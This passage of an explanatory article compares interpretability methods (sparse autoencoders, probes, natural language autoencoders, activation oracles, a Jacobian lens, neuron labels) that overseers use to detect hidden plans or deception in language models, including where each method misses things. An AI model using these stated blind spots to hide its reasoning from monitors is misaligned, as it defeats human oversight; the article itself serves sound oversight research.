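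Nanda's other objection, which is more relevant to hidden cognition, is that knowing a neuron's main function doesn't guarantee a complete picture. According to Hindustan Times, he said that a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when combined with one for socks. Small "offshoots" could matter for the same reason. If 99% of a neuron's activity serves a harmless function, an accurate label for that function would still leave out the other 1%.

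Readable neurons also wouldn't rule out superposition in the residual stream, where most of the SAEs described here were trained. The hypothetical model's 2.6 million neurons all write to a residual stream with 8,192 dimensions. Even if each neuron had only one meaning, there would be about 320 neurons per dimension, so their directions would have to overlap. Neurons with several meanings don't prove superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that they can also arise when a model represents some features nonlinearly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clean examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models.

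There are also too few neurons for every rare concept to have its own. Even a dictionary with 12 million live latents lacked one for many London boroughs. A model with a few million neurons that each represented a single concept would have to represent most specific things as combinations of neurons, which an overseer would still have to interpret.

Cammarata calls his claim a working hypothesis. He says the results were similar in larger models, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and open weights (Kimi, 2026). A companion paper is supposed to give the details, but IBTimes UK described it as still to come. No other group appears to have repeated the Qwen3-32B audit yet, which would be hard to do without the paper's methods.

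### Comparing the methods

| Method | Training cost | Labels required | Can it find the unexpected? | How to check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | About $115,000 for one site in the hypothetical case | None for training, then a description of each latent | Yes, if the dictionary has a latent for it | Try the description on new text, or suppress the latent |
| Probe | Very low | Confirmed examples of the property | No | Score new examples with known answers |
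| Natural language autoencoder | About $1,400 for reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 27B, plus a high cost per activation read | None from people, but summaries from another model | Yes | Compare claims with the text, look for repetition, or edit the explanation and steer the model |
| Activation oracle | Fine-tuning of one language model | Questions with known answers | Only if someone asks about it | Reword the question, or use another method |
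| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer, from 1,000 prompts | None | Yes, for concepts with a one-token name | Remove the concept and see whether behaviour changes |
| Neurons | None | A description of each neuron | Possibly | Try the description on new text, including text that should leave the neuron inactive |

An overseer can combine these methods, using one that needs little compute to choose which tokens to examine with one that needs more. Suppose a probe or the Jacobian lens flags one token in 1,000 during a 100,000-token session. An NLA would then read 100 activations and write about 50,000 tokens, instead of the 50 million needed to cover the whole session. The combination would still miss anything the first method failed to flag, so the overseer should also have the NLA read some tokens chosen at random.

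Agreement between the methods can be misleading, because they all read the same model. A deception probe, a "deception" neuron and an NLA explanation could all respond to a spy novel the model is summarising. Evidence from outside the activations, such as the faulty training examples behind the Russian answers, is more convincing.
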